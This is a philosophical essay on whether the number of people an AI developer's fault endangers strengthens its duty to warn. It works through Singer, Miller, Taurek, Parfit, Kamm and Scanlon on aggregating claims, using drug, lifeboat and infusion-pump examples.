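# Does a threat to billions strengthen an AI developer's duty to warn? The ethics of adding up harms

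## What would it mean for numbers to make a duty to warn stronger?

A duty to warn is a duty to tell people about a danger one knows of, so that they can protect themselves or object. A psychologist can have this duty when a patient threatens someone, and a carmaker can have it when it discovers a fault in its brakes. AI developers are a newer case. They test their own systems, so they may learn of a danger long before the people exposed to it do.

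Philosophers have disputed since the 1970s whether having more people on one side of a choice gives that side more moral weight. Hiding a threat to the whole world seems far worse than hiding a threat to one customer, which suggests that the duty to warn is stronger when more people are in danger, but each of the billions has only one life to lose, just as the customer does.

AI developers already face this question, both for threats to a few people and for threats to very many. In September 2026 the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The government asserted that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the shooting, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026). Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies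 no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released.

### Why knowing of a danger brings a duty

In an example from the philosopher Peter Singer, a passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by must wade in, even if it means getting muddy clothes. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, David Miller argues that this duty exists because the victim faces severe harm and the rescuer can prevent it with little sacrifice. On his account, the child has a right to be rescued, and a passer-by who walks on violates that right.

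Miller adds that the rescuer must normally be close to the victim, and a software company may be a continent away from its users. But one of his reasons for this condition is that closeness usually leaves the victim dependent on one person's decision, and he accepts that such dependence could sometimes arise at a distance. It does arise when only the developer knows of a fault, because nobody else can warn the people at risk.

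Warning people is also less demanding than rescuing them. In *Informed Bystanders' Duty to Warn*, the legal scholar Bachar (2024) calls the duty to warn narrower than the duty to rescue and easier to justify. Under the common law, a bystander generally has no legal duty to warn strangers. The best-known exception is the 1976 Californian case *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, in which the court held that a psychologist had a duty to warn the future victim of a dangerous patient. Bachar sees at least a moral case for warning whenever a bystander has credible information about a coming harm and the burden of passing it on is low compared with that harm. Neither condition refers to the number of people in danger. Bachar also notes that it is unclear how far the *Tarasoff* duty extends when there is more than a single, identifiable victim.

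### Why a developer is more than a bystander

A developer whose system creates the danger is in a different position from someone who only hears about it. In *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, Abraham and Kendrick (2019) give the standard legal contrast: the law expects a driver to stop for someone crossing the road, but it doesn't expect a passer-by to pull that person to safety. A company that has released a faulty system looks much more like the driver. Abraham and Kendrick think lawyers make too much of the contrast, because many supposed failures to act could equally count as ordinary careless conduct.

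Two examples from Burri and Christie's *On the enforceability of poverty-related responsibilities* show how much this matters. In the first, a mudslide will kill two villagers unless an uninvolved bystander runs to warn them. She must warn them if it means missing a film, but she need not if there is a real risk that the mud will bury her. In the second, the mudslide will kill two villagers only if she crosses a certain passage. Most moral philosophers hold that she must wait, even if a murderer is chasing her and will kill her if she does.

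Two villagers are at stake in both cases, but what morality can require her to give up has risen from an evening's entertainment to her life, purely because her relation to the danger has changed. So it would be a mistake to compare a bystander who knows of a threat to one person with a developer that threatens billions, and attribute the whole difference in their duties to the numbers.

A developer that has already released its system doesn't exactly fit either mudslide case, because the slide is under way and the developer started it. Barry and Øverland argue in *Responding to Global Poverty* that people who give rise to a harm have more stringent responsibilities to address it than people who can only help. They distinguish between doing harm, enabling others to do it, and allowing it to happen, and they hold that enablers have more stringent responsibilities than those who merely allow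 harm. A medical program that gives a fatal dose would be a case of doing harm. If a chatbot helps a killer with his plans, its developer has at most enabled the harm, so its duty is probably weaker than if it had done the harm, though still stronger than a stranger's.

### Two cases that differ only in number

To isolate the effect of numbers, everything else has to stay fixed. Take two cases.

In the one-person case, a developer learns that a fault in its system exposes one user to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. The fault occurs only on a rare combination of equipment that a single user owns. The developer does not know who that user is, so it would have to post a public notice to warn them.

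In the billions case, the developer learns of a fault that exposes each of 8 billion people to the same one-in-a-thousand risk. It would again warn by posting a public notice, and would lose just as many sales and suffer just as much embarrassment. In both cases the developer made the fault and is equally certain of it, and nobody has agreed to the risk or could have found out about it.

Each person's prospects are therefore the same in both cases, but the expected number of deaths is 0.001 in one and 8 million in the other. A real threat to everybody would also differ in other ways. For instance, warning of it might cause panic or cost far more. The two cases leave out such differences because they would be reasons to treat the cases differently even if numbers as such didn't matter.

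### Claims, directed duties, stringency and aggregation

The debate runs on four terms, all of which have homely counterparts.

A claim is one person's moral demand on an agent, and its strength depends on what that person stands to lose. In an emergency ward, the patient with chest pain has a stronger claim on the doctor than the patient with a sprained wrist. Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* sets out a more exact version from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, in which a claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it. A person with nothing at stake has no claim. Writers often call a claim a "complaint" when they want to stress that the person is objecting to something.

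A directed duty is one that an agent owes to a particular person, and breaking it wrongs that person. In an example from de Kenessey (2019), someone who stamps on your sand castle for fun does wrong and also wrongs you. Likewise, Hedahl (2013) writes in *The Significance of a Duty's Direction* that when Tom breaks his promise to Mary, the person he wrongs is Mary. A developer that keeps silent in the one-person case wrongs the user in this sense.

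A duty's stringency is its strength, measured by how much sacrifice it can require and which competing considerations it outweighs. Barry and Øverland contrast the duty not to break an innocent person's limbs, which holds even when keeping it requires great sacrifice, with the duty not to be impolite, which does not.

Aggregation means combining the harms or claims of different people into a total that can outweigh another person's harm or claim. Suppose that letting an ambulance through will delay a thousand commuters by ten minutes each. Someone who aggregates without limit adds up the minutes, about a week in total, and asks whether they outweigh what the patient stands to lose. Someone who rejects aggregation compares the patient's loss with each commuter's ten minutes separately. Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, points out that the usual argument for saving the larger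 group has two steps: that one must do the greater good, and that several people's goods add up to a greater good. A critic can reject either step. For example, a critic could accept that eight million deaths are a worse event than one death but deny that this total settles how anyone ought to act.

### Five places where the number might matter

People can mean several things by "stronger" when they say a threat to billions makes the duty to warn stronger, and a view that is right about one may be wrong about another.

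1. The number might decide whether there is a duty at all. It does not do so in the running pair, because a one-in-a-thousand risk of death is already enough to require a cheap notice. It could do so where each person's stake is tiny, such as a one-in-a-million chance of a headache. Miller treats a duty as something more than a reason: normally only another duty can defeat it, and breaking it exposes a person to blame. Perhaps a large enough crowd can turn a mere reason to post a notice into a duty.

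2. It might raise the sacrifice that the duty requires of the warner. This is the easiest of the five to put into figures, as the paragraphs below do.

3. It might allow the duty to defeat other people's claims. Suppose that the notice would reveal a customer's private records or damage an innocent contractor's name. Bachar counts privacy and defamation among the interests that weigh against warning. The loss here falls on someone who did not create the danger, so a view about what the developer must give up does not settle what the contractor must put up with.

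4. It might determine who hears first, when the developer cannot reach everybody at the same moment.

5. It might make a failure to warn a graver wrong. Gravity is separate from stringency. Someone could hold that the developer needs no better excuse for silence in the billions case than in the one-person case, and also that, without an excuse, its silence in the billions case is far worse.

For the sacrifice, Barry and Øverland supply useful terms. The necessary cost is what an agent would in fact have to bear to achieve some end, and the required cost is the most that morality can ask the agent to bear for it. The agent has the responsibility only if the necessary cost is no greater than the required cost. Write N for the necessary cost of warning and R(n) for the required cost when n people are at risk. The developer must then warn whenever

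N ≤ R(n).

The dispute is over how the required sacrifice, R(n), changes as n grows. If claims simply add up, R(n) = n × R(1). If they do not combine at all, R(n) = R(1) for every n. Intermediate views are also possible, such as that R(n) rises at first and then levels off.

Invented figures show how far apart the two extremes are. Suppose the developer can be morally required to give up at most $10 million to warn one person, and that warning would cost it $50 million. It may then stay silent when only one person is at risk. If claims add up, the limit for eight billion people is $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year, so no cost a company could face would excuse silence. If claims do not combine, the limit is still $10 million, and the developer may keep silent towards all of humanity to save $50 million. Many people will find that hard to believe, and it is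 probably the most uncomfortable result for anyone who says that numbers never count.

### One warning can serve everyone

Most examples in the philosophical literature involve a means of rescue that can't save everyone. Pummer, in *Saving the Many or the Few*, imagines three strangers drowning to the left and one to the right, and a single lifebuoy. John Taurek, who opened the modern debate, described a drug that could save either one person or five others. Henning describes a lifeboat that can reach only one of two islands. In such cases the rescuer can't satisfy one group's claims without leaving the other's unsatisfied, and the argument is about which group to save.

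By the definition Tomlin takes from Voorhoeve, claims compete only if they cannot all be satisfied together. Unlike the claims to Taurek's drug, the 8 billion claims to a warning do not compete with one another, because the same public notice can inform everyone. Agreeing with Taurek about the drug therefore doesn't commit one to any view on whether the developer must post its notice. The reasons against posting it come from the developer's own interests or from the harm it would do to third parties.

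This also removes an excuse. Miller argues that a rescuer who can save only one of two people does not wrong the one he leaves, because he is fulfilling his duty to the other. Miller credits the point to Elizabeth Anscombe, who conceded that a rescuer wrongs both people if he does nothing. A developer that stays silent resembles the rescuer who does nothing, because it cannot tell any of the people at risk that it was helping someone else.

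Warnings are sometimes scarce. If the fault is a security hole, a public notice would also alert attackers, so the developer may prefer to inform hospitals or power companies privately, one at a time. Staff can make only so many calls in an hour, so the people waiting for a call are competing, and the lifebuoy cases apply fairly directly. This is the fourth of the five places, and the arguments about scarce rescue need further support before they can be applied to the other four.

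### Two answers

On one view, each person at risk gives the developer a reason to warn, and these reasons add up. With 8 billion people at risk, they outweigh nearly any reason to stay silent, so the duty to warn is overwhelmingly strong. This view explains why concealing a danger to the world seems monstrous, and it fits how people ordinarily judge disasters by how many people die.

The rival answer is that the developer owes the same duty to more people, and that the added numbers don't make the duty to any of them stricter. On this view, the single user has a claim because her own life is at risk. Each of the 8 billion has an equally strong claim for the same reason, since none of them stands to lose more than one life.

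An ordinary promise shows why both answers appeal to people. A teacher tells each of thirty pupils that she will return their essays on Friday. No pupil has a stronger claim on her than he would have as her only pupil, and if she fails, each can complain only about his own late essay. This favours the second answer. But suppose a friend offers her a concert ticket for Thursday night, when she had planned to do the marking. Many would say that she could let down one pupil for the concert but not a whole class. If they are right, the thirty claims together outweigh the concert, although one alone would not. A defender of the second answer has to explain that judgement without adding up the claims, or reject it.

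The two answers agree about the running pair of cases as described. Posting the notice is a small burden and the harm is death, so on both answers the developer must post it, whether the threat is to one person or to 8 billion. The answers differ when warning would burden the developer more than a single person could demand, or when the burden would fall on a bystander.

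## Why did Taurek deny that numbers count, and was Parfit right to reject his view?

John Taurek (1977) argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* that someone who can help only one of two groups need give no weight to how many people are in each. His argument supports the view that a threat to billions brings the same duty as a threat to one person, only owed to more people. Parfit (1978) considered Taurek's arguments one at a time in *Innumerate Ethics* and rejected them all. Neither philosopher wrote about warnings, so applying their dispute to a developer takes some care.

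### The drug and the six patients

Taurek borrowed his main example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A man owns a supply of a life-saving drug, and six people will die without it. One of the six needs the whole supply to survive, while each of the other five needs only a fifth of it, so the owner must decide whether to save the one or the five.

Most people answer that, other things being equal, the owner should save the five. Other things might not be equal if, for example, the one were close to discovering a wonder drug, or the owner had promised him the dose. Without such facts, the usual reasoning is that five deaths are worse than one, and that the owner, who can prevent either but not both, must prevent the worse. Taurek rejected this reasoning, and with it the duty to save the five. He thought the owner was free to save either the five or the one.

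### Saving someone you like

Suppose the one who needs the whole supply is David, whom the owner knows and likes, and the five are strangers. Taurek thought the owner could give David the drug without acting wrongly, and he suspected many people would agree. But the owner's liking for David is only a preference, which doesn't make David's death a worse event or oblige the owner to save him. If the badness of five deaths obliged the owner to save the five, a preference could hardly release him. An army doctor with five soldiers to treat and the last of the army's supply isn't permitted to give it to a foreigner just because he likes him. Since the private owner apparently may give the drug to David, Taurek concluded that he was never obliged to save the five.

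As Parfit pointed out, how convincing this is depends on how close David is to the owner. If David is a mere acquaintance, one can agree that a preference is too weak to cancel a duty to save five lives, and conclude that the owner must save the five after all. If the owner loves David, letting him die would be a terrible loss for the owner, and even a serious duty to strangers might give way to that. The army doctor's duty might not, because he took on a special obligation when he accepted the post.

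Parfit seems right about this. The course notes *Taurek's Three Arguments* call it skilful to choose someone the owner merely "knows and likes", because real friends may have rights to each other's help, which would create a special obligation. But the weaker the tie, the harder it is to believe that it permits the owner to let five people die. The argument is therefore especially weak for a developer that telephones a favoured client and leaves five others unwarned.

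### What David may do for himself

Taurek had another argument for readers who would condemn the owner. In it, the drug belongs to David, who may surely take it himself. None of the five has a claim on it, so the five together have none, and they would be murderers if they took it by force.

He then extended David's permission to everyone else. Suppose B can either spare himself some loss or spare C a different loss, but not both. If B may spare himself, a third party may also spare B, unless the third party has a special obligation to C. The third party would only be taking B's side, and it would be strange if morality forbade anyone else to care about B's welfare as much as B does. *Taurek's Three Arguments* turns this into a principle about accomplices, that David may do with help whatever he may do alone.

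Many people think that B need not give up an arm to save the life of C, a stranger. If they are right, the principle implies that a passer-by who could save C's life without losing anything himself may save B's arm instead and let C die. Taurek accepted this consequence, and he suspected that people who find it shocking half believe that B ought to sacrifice the arm.

Parfit set out the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

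- (A) Someone who can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, at no cost to himself, ought to save the life.
- (B) He need not save the stranger's life at the cost of his own arm.
- (C) Whether he ought to save the life cannot depend on whether it would cost him nothing or his own arm.

Someone who accepts (B) and (C) has to give up (A). Parfit gives up (C) instead. On his view B's permission is agent-relative, meaning that B may give extra weight to his own interests, but strangers may not give B's interests that extra weight. Anyone whose own arm is at stake may save it, but the passer-by's arm is not at stake. The remark about caring for B's welfare as much as B does doesn't help. If it means that the passer-by loves B, the case is no longer about strangers. If it means that the passer-by may give a stranger the same priority that the stranger may give himself, it just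 repeats (C).

This is the most successful of the replies. It explains why David may keep his drug without implying anything about what a third party may do, and it preserves (A), which hardly anyone wants to abandon. A defender of Taurek can still keep (C) and accept its implications, which are slightly less implausible than Parfit suggested. Parfit inferred that a bystander would be free to relieve one stranger's minor pain rather than another's agony. But Taurek allowed that C's loss can be so much greater than B's that B himself ought to prefer that C be spared, and then a third party should spare C too. Taurek was committed to letting people save one person's arm rather than another's life, but this did not extend to losses as trivial as an umbrella.

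Accepting that consequence also protects him from an objection. Cohen's *Don't Count on Taurek* presents Michael Otsuka's argument that people who refuse to add up claims will make circular judgements about whom to help. Four people are paralysed in all their limbs, and a doctor has three pills. A, B and C would each regain the use of both arms with one pill, and further pills would do nothing more for them. Susan, the fourth patient, would regain one arm with one pill, both arms with two, and both arms and a leg with three.

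Suppose the doctor compares people one at a time and always favours whoever has more to gain. She should give A, B and C a pill each rather than divert C's pill to Susan, because C would lose two arms and Susan would gain one. For the same reason she should not divert B's pill next, or then A's. But if she compares giving A, B and C a pill each directly with giving Susan all three, she should choose Susan, who would recover three limbs when nobody else would recover more than two. So whichever option she chooses, this rule implies that she should have chosen another.

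The circle depends on the rule that the person with more to gain must take priority. Muñoz (2022) points out in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* that Taurek would deny this rule. Cohen tries to repair the argument with a rule that covers only significant differences in suffering. In his example, Captain Kirk can save either Spock or Uhura from falling into a volcano, and Spock would suffer much more because he is half Vulcan. It seems clear to Cohen that Kirk must save Spock. But Uhura would surely be allowed to save herself if the choice were hers, and on the accomplice principle that is enough to allow Kirk to save her. Someone prepared to save one stranger's arm over another's life would probably accept this conclusion.

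### "Worse for whom?"

If someone told David to hand over the drug because five deaths are far worse than one, Taurek thinks David could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" For each of the six people, including David, his or her own death would be worse. Taurek would not call either outcome worse without saying for whom or for what purpose.

Taurek argued that to judge one outcome worse in itself is to admit that one ought to prefer the other, and that preferring the worse outcome is a moral failing. David prefers the outcome in which he lives and the five die, and Taurek saw no moral failing in that. He concluded that this outcome cannot be the worse one.

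Parfit denied that preferring the worse outcome is always a failing. David can admit that it would be worse if the five died and still prefer to live, because the better outcome would require too great a sacrifice from him. This refutes the argument, although it doesn't prove that five deaths are worse than one.

Parfit also thought it dangerous to say that no outcome is ever simply worse than another. If the only general reason to prevent an outcome is that it would be simply worse than the alternative, and no outcome ever is, then nobody has a reason to prevent even a disaster that is worse for everyone. Muñoz gives a good reply on Taurek's behalf. If one outcome is better for Alex and no worse for anybody else, anyone who cares about Alex will prefer it, without having to add up everyone's welfare. Concern for each person separately is enough whenever helping someone makes nobody else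 worse off.

This answer creates another problem, however. Suppose the owner can use half the drug to save Aaron and the other half to save Alex, or all of it to save Betty. According to Muñoz, a Taurekian must say that saving only Aaron is as good as saving only Betty, and that saving only Betty is as good as saving both Aaron and Alex. But the Taurekian must also say that saving only Aaron is worse than saving both, because it lets Alex die for nothing. "At least as good as" is then not transitive, unlike "at least as tall as". Muñoz doesn't think this refutes the view, since a Taurekian could say that how good an option is depends on what it is compared with. Still, that is a large concession to make in order to defend tossing a coin.

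### Do separate losses add up?

Taurek's best-known argument rests on the fact that if five people die, nobody suffers five deaths, just as many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's having a migraine. He wrote that he is moved to help someone by what the loss means to the person who would suffer it, and David's loss means as much to David as any of the five losses means to its victim.

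Taurek contrasted people with things. If a fire threatened six objects that he valued equally, five in one room and one in another, he would save the five because together they were worth five times as much to him. The loss of an arm from Michelangelo's *Pietà* matters to people who admire the statue, whereas a person's loss of an arm matters because that person will miss it. Taurek thought that counting people meant treating them like the objects in the fire.

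Parfit replied by considering sums within a single life. A woman might reasonably decide that fifty minor headaches, spread over a year, would be worse than one migraine. She would suffer more in total, even though she would never feel all fifty at once. If fifty people had one of those headaches each, there would be about as much suffering. Parfit contrasted this with C. S. Lewis's view that there is no more pain when two people have toothache than when one does, since nobody feels both. Parfit objected that one could equally say that nobody feels Monday's pain and Tuesday's pain at the same moment, which would reduce the suffering in the world to whatever fits into an instant.

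So it makes sense to speak of a sum of suffering, and more people in pain means more pain. Parfit himself was careful to say that it is a further claim that the larger sum matters more morally. A defender of Taurek can accept that pains add up and dispute only this further claim. The woman has a reason to swap her fifty headaches for one migraine because all fifty are hers. A person who would get a migraine in place of fifty strangers' headaches doesn't have that reason. Parfit had less to say against this version of the view. He said in 1978 that he could think of nobody besides Lewis who held it, but that doesn't show it is false.

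Parfit undermined one source of support for Taurek's view. Taurek had called it a natural extension of the common belief that one should spare a single person a great harm rather than spare many people much smaller ones. Parfit suspected that people believe this because the single person would usually end up worst off. To test this, he imagined a choice between saving one person with arthritis from going blind and saving any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness is the greater harm, but the blind people, if not helped, would have both conditions. Anyone who hesitates to help the one person here is considering more than how each person's loss compares with each other person's, and concern for whoever would end up worst off could explain the original belief.

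### The coin toss and equal concern

When the owner has no special attachment to any of the six, Taurek would toss a coin to choose between the five and the one, giving each person a fifty-fifty chance. He would do the same for fifty people against one, because he could not see how "the mere addition of numbers should change anything". Tossing a coin saves three of the six people on average, whereas choosing the larger group saves five. With fifty against one, the coin toss saves 25.5 people on average instead of fifty.

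Taurek wrote that he *would* toss a coin to decide whom to save, but never that everyone must. Doggett (2014) shows in *What Would Taurek Do?* that many philosophers misreport him on this point. Doggett repeats a story from Frances Kamm that Taurek's interest in the problem began with conflicts among his own children, and remarks that a parent who settles such a conflict with eeny-meeny-miney-moe does nothing wrong. But a rescuer may not pick the richest or the cleverest.

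Parfit granted that there is some reason to give people equal chances. If a rescuer can save only one of two people, she loses nothing by tossing a coin. If she can save either one stranger's life or another's arm, tossing a coin gives the second person a chance, but the first may die as a result, so Parfit thought she should save the life. He thought the same reasoning applied to one life against five. David, the one, is unlucky to be outnumbered, but tossing a coin could only shift the bad luck to other people.

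Taurek's case for flipping a coin rests on an idea about equality. He ended his article by asking whether a policy of always saving the larger group could express equal concern for everyone. Parfit ended his by insisting that it does: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

The inference in this famous line fails. *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) compares ways of choosing whom to save with ways of counting votes. Suppose a rescuer can save either Al or both Bob and Cait, and each votes for his or her own rescue. Under majority rule, Bob and Cait win. Nobody's vote is special, since the result would be the same if any two people swapped places and the group sizes stayed the same. Under unanimity rule, an option wins only if everybody prefers it, so Al can block the others and they can block him. This rule also treats every vote the same. Parfit's view resembles majority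 rule in this case and Taurek's resembles unanimity rule, so both give each person an equal say.

Equality therefore favours neither Taurek nor Parfit. Muñoz finds Taurek's indifference to numbers barely credible, but he conjectures that no argument from neutral premises will refute it. He takes this idea partly from Taurek's reply to Parfit, published posthumously in 2021. If he is right, one can reasonably reject Taurek's view because its verdicts are so hard to believe, but not because it treats people as unequal.

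### The captain and the volcano

Taurek expected readers to find one case embarrassing for him. A volcano erupts on an island where many people are waiting for evacuation at the north end and a handful at the south. The only Coast Guard ship is midway between them. Its captain, who has read Taurek's article, tosses a coin and heads south.

Taurek conceded that the captain may well have a duty to sail north, but he disputed where the duty comes from. The ship isn't the captain's property. The islanders have equal claims on it, perhaps because they paid for it, so the captain has to be able to justify his choice to each of them and may not favour his friends. If the islanders had settled on a policy before the eruption, when nobody knew where they would be, they could all have agreed to send the ship to the larger group, since that would give each of them the best chance of rescue.

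The arithmetic is easy to supply. Let the larger group have *m* members and the smaller *k*, and let each islander be equally likely to occupy any of the *m* + *k* places. A policy of saving the larger group gives each of them a chance of

*m* / (*m* + *k*).

With five against one, the chance is five in six, compared with one in two for a coin toss. With fifty against one, it is about 98 per cent. The case for going to the larger group grows stronger as the imbalance grows, and nobody has to add up lives or agree that his own is worth less than several others.

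But the agreement depends on people not knowing whether the policy will work against them. If most people live permanently in the north, the southerners know that it will. They would pay as much as the northerners for a smaller chance of rescue. Taurek thought they could fairly hold out for lower contributions or something else in return, and that it would be sophistry for the northerners to tell them morality requires them to accept.

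Parfit agreed that it would be unfair to charge David a full share for a rescue service that will always save the other five, but he denied that this is a reason to toss coins. If David stood to lose only his umbrella, it would be just as unfair to make him pay for a service that always put the five's lives first, but nobody would toss a coin between five lives and an umbrella. The five should instead pay David's share. This solution works well where the claim to rescue comes from having paid. It works less well where people have the claim for some other reason, such as living on the island, because then there is no share to refund.

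### When the rescuer does not know who is where

Taurek may concede more than he intended in the captain's case. *Save the Five* applies the same reasoning to a case without any agreement or shared property. Someone has rolled a die to decide which of six people will be alone on a small island, while the other five go to a bigger one. The rescuer must send the ship now, without knowing the result.

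Alex is one of the six, and his number is 1. The rescuer has two buttons, one that saves Alex only if the die came up 1 and another that saves him only if it didn't. She should press the second, which gives him five chances in six instead of one. If she has a separate pair of buttons for each of the six people, the same reasoning applies to each pair, because pressing the better button improves one person's chances and takes nothing from anyone else. Pressing the better button for all six has the same effect as sending the ship to the bigger island, so she saves the larger number without ever weighing five lives against one.

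A Taurekian can object that the case is different once the rescuer knows who is alone. *Save the Five* asks how much she would have to know. Learning that the person on the small island comes second in alphabetical order could hardly matter, and it's hard to see why learning a surname or seeing a photograph should matter either. Perhaps detailed knowledge of everyone's life would. In that case, indifference to numbers is defensible only for a rescuer who knows all six people well and has no special concern for any of them, which must be rare.

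This argument has a gap, because by the time the ship sails, the sixth person is already on the small island, and sending the ship to the other one gives him no chance in any sense he would care about. A Taurekian might insist that the rescuer has to justify her choice to him given where he actually is, not where he might be for all she knows. Still, a developer hardly ever knows who its system endangers, and if what it can justify depends on what it knows, the original argument applies to nearly every case the developer will face.

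### Is a developer more like the owner or the captain?

In some ways a developer is like the man with the drug. It pays its own engineers, it found the fault through its own testing, and the public has not jointly paid it for a warning service. If these were the only relevant facts, the developer could choose whom to warn as freely as the man could choose whom to save.

However, Taurek's conclusions all hold only "special obligations apart". In the terms of *Taurek's Three Arguments*, he was writing about benevolence, which responds to people's needs, and not about justice, which responds to their rights. David may keep his drug because the five have no right to it. People whom a developer has put in danger are in a stronger position, because the developer is responsible for their needing help. It has to be able to justify itself to each of them, and it can't do so by saying that it preferred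 someone else. In this respect the developer resembles the captain, while an outside researcher who happens to find a flaw in another company's system is much closer to the owner.

The comparison with the captain isn't perfect, because nobody at risk has agreed to any policy on warnings. But Taurek needed the islanders' agreement only "theoretically", and most people could accept a rule that larger groups are warned first, since they cannot tell which group a future fault will put them in. People who speak a minority language, or who rely on equipment that hardly anyone else still uses, know they will nearly always be in the smaller group, like the southerners, and can reasonably ask for something in exchange. A developer could meet their complaint by preparing translations in advance or keeping a second team on call, which is close in spirit to paying David's share.

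### One telephone call, two clinics

Suppose a developer's software controls the pumps that feed medicine into patients' veins. At 11:40 an engineer discovers that a faulty update will make the pumps in two clinics deliver fatal doses at noon. The nurses can't unplug the pumps, because the patients would die without the medicine. The engineer can talk a nurse through a safe shutdown by phone, but this takes twenty minutes, and nobody else knows the procedure. One clinic has five patients on the pumps and the other has one.

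Here the engineer can't warn some patients without leaving the others unwarned, so the drug case applies. If she were an outsider with no special obligations, Taurek would let her ring either clinic, and in her place he would toss a coin. Parfit would say she should ring the clinic with five patients. Anscombe's point about rescuers implies that neither the lone patient nor the five could complain of being wronged if she rang the other clinic.

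But she works for the developer, whose update is about to kill these people, so she has to ask what rule all six could have accepted beforehand. If each of them was equally likely to be the one alone, the answer is to ring the five, which gives each patient five chances in six of being in the clinic she rings. She reaches the same answer if she knows only that six strangers are in danger and one of them is alone. The case is harder if the lone patient lives in a village whose clinic will never have more than one pump. A rule of ringing the larger clinic could never have helped him, and by the argument about the southerners he had no reason to accept it without compensation. It is more natural to conclude that the developer should have trained somebody in the village months earlier than that the engineer should toss a coin at twenty to twelve.

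Suppose instead that the only way to alert the larger clinic is a signal that stops the sixth patient's pump and kills him. The engineer would then be killing someone, not just failing to save him. *Taurek's Three Arguments* illustrates this difference with another of Foot's examples, in which a surgeon could save five patients by taking one person's organs. That person's right not to be killed rules this out, however many patients it would save. Nobody in the drug case can complain that this right would be violated, so neither Taurek's answer to that case nor Parfit's settles whether the engineer may send the signal.

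### Warning nobody

A rescuer in the drug case could also let all six die. Taurek mentioned this option in his first footnote and set it aside, adding that he was not arguing for or against its permissibility. Later writers mostly assume he thought it wrong. Cohen builds this assumption into every position he discusses, and Doggett and Muñoz both read it into the article. But *Save the Five* observes that the footnote leaves the question open. The article doesn't give a developer permission to keep quiet on either reading, because it defends only helping one group at the expense of another.

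In the billions case, one notice serves everyone, so nobody is in David's position and there is no conflict to settle by tossing a coin. Refusing to count doesn't excuse a partial warning either. Muñoz notes that a Taurekian may not save only Bob when the same dose would save both Bob and Cait, because Cait would die for nothing. By the same reasoning, a developer that can publish its notice to the world may not send it only to paying customers if the wider notice costs no more and harms nobody. Each person left out would have her own complaint, and nobody would have a competing claim.

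A developer that wants to protect its sales from people it has endangered cannot defend itself by comparison with David, because David was protecting his life and the five had no claim on his drug. It needs a different defence, and whether the size of the crowd makes that defence harder is a question about sacrifice. Taurek's remarks on a crowd that asks one person to suffer for it, and a puzzle about heroic rescues that Parfit later added in *Correspondence* (1979), are more relevant to that question than Taurek's drug case.

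## Can the larger number win without adding up claims?

Many philosophers share Taurek's dislike of adding up different people's losses, but they cannot accept that a rescuer may save one stranger and let five die. They want a reason to save the five that doesn't depend on adding up their losses. The best-known attempt comes from Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon, whose arguments are so similar that critics usually discuss them together. If they are right, a developer that can reach only one of two groups in time must warn the larger, even though no one's claim adds to anyone else's.

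### Why contractualism struggles with numbers

According to Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. For example, it is wrong for carmakers to keep quiet about faulty brakes, because a driver could reasonably reject a principle that lets them do so. Such a principle would put her life at risk for the sake of a company's sales.

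Under what philosophers call the individualist restriction, a person may object to a principle only because of what it would do to her own life, interests or standing. She may not object on behalf of a group, or because the principle would produce more harm in total. According to Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Scanlon thought this restriction followed from the ideal behind the theory, that people should be able to justify their conduct to each person it affects.

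The restriction helps contractualists reject the utilitarian view that we should let one person die if that spares enough other people a headache. Contractualists use pairwise comparison, weighing one person's claim against one other person's at a time. Nobody with a headache can object as strongly as the person who would die, however many headaches there are.

But pairwise comparison gives no answer when everyone has the same amount to lose. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett 2009) gives an example in which Alan, Bob and Christine will all die without medicine. Alan needs the whole supply, while Bob and Christine need only half each. If the rescuer saves Alan, Bob and Christine can each object that they will die. If she saves Bob and Christine, Alan can make the same objection. All three objections are equally strong, and the restriction forbids combining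 Bob's and Christine's. Contractualism therefore seems to lead to Taurek's conclusion that the rescuer may save either Alan or the other two.

### Balancing claims and breaking ties

Scanlon's way out, in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, builds the example up one person at a time.

1. Only Alan needs the medicine. The rescuer must save him.
2. Bob needs it too, and there is enough for only one of them. Bob's claim balances Alan's, so the rescuer may save either.
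3. Christine joins Bob, and the medicine that would save Bob can now save them both. If the rescuer may still choose Alan, she may decide exactly as she would have done if Christine had not been there.
4. Christine can reasonably reject a principle that allows this. Alan's need and Bob's need each changed what the rescuer had to do, and hers has changed nothing.
5. To give Christine's life the same importance as the other two, the rescuer must let it break the tie. She must save Bob and Christine.

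In step 4, Christine objects to how the rescuer treats her. She speaks only for herself, not for Bob, and doesn't claim that two deaths are worse than one. Zhang points out that contractualism has always had room for complaints like this, since people have reason to mind being ignored or demeaned as well as being harmed. So one person could have a better complaint than another even though, as Taurek noticed, nobody in such a case has more to lose than anybody else.

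Kamm puts the idea in terms of pairs. In a passage Doggett quotes, she says each person's interests should be "balanced against those of one person on the opposing side", and that the people left over in the larger group help decide the matter. With five people against one, there is one pair and four people are left over.

A rescuer could also take Christine into account without automatically saving the larger group. She could hold a weighted lottery in which Christine's presence changes the odds, giving Bob and Christine a two-in-three chance of being saved and Alan a one-in-three chance. Scanlon replied that Christine's need is a reason to save her, and that once the rescuer has taken everyone's need into account she has no cause to "reshuffle the moral deck". Zhang adds that nobody would hold a lottery between one person's life and another's arm, however heavily it favoured the life, because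 there is plainly more reason to save the life. A supporter of the lottery will reply that it isn't plain that there is more reason to save two lives than one.

### Does Taurek ignore the extra person?

Doggett thinks the argument goes wrong at step 3. Even on Taurek's view, Christine's arrival changes what the rescuer may do. The rescuer may now save Christine, and if she saves Bob she must save Christine as well. The form of her obligation stays the same, since she must still save one group or the other.

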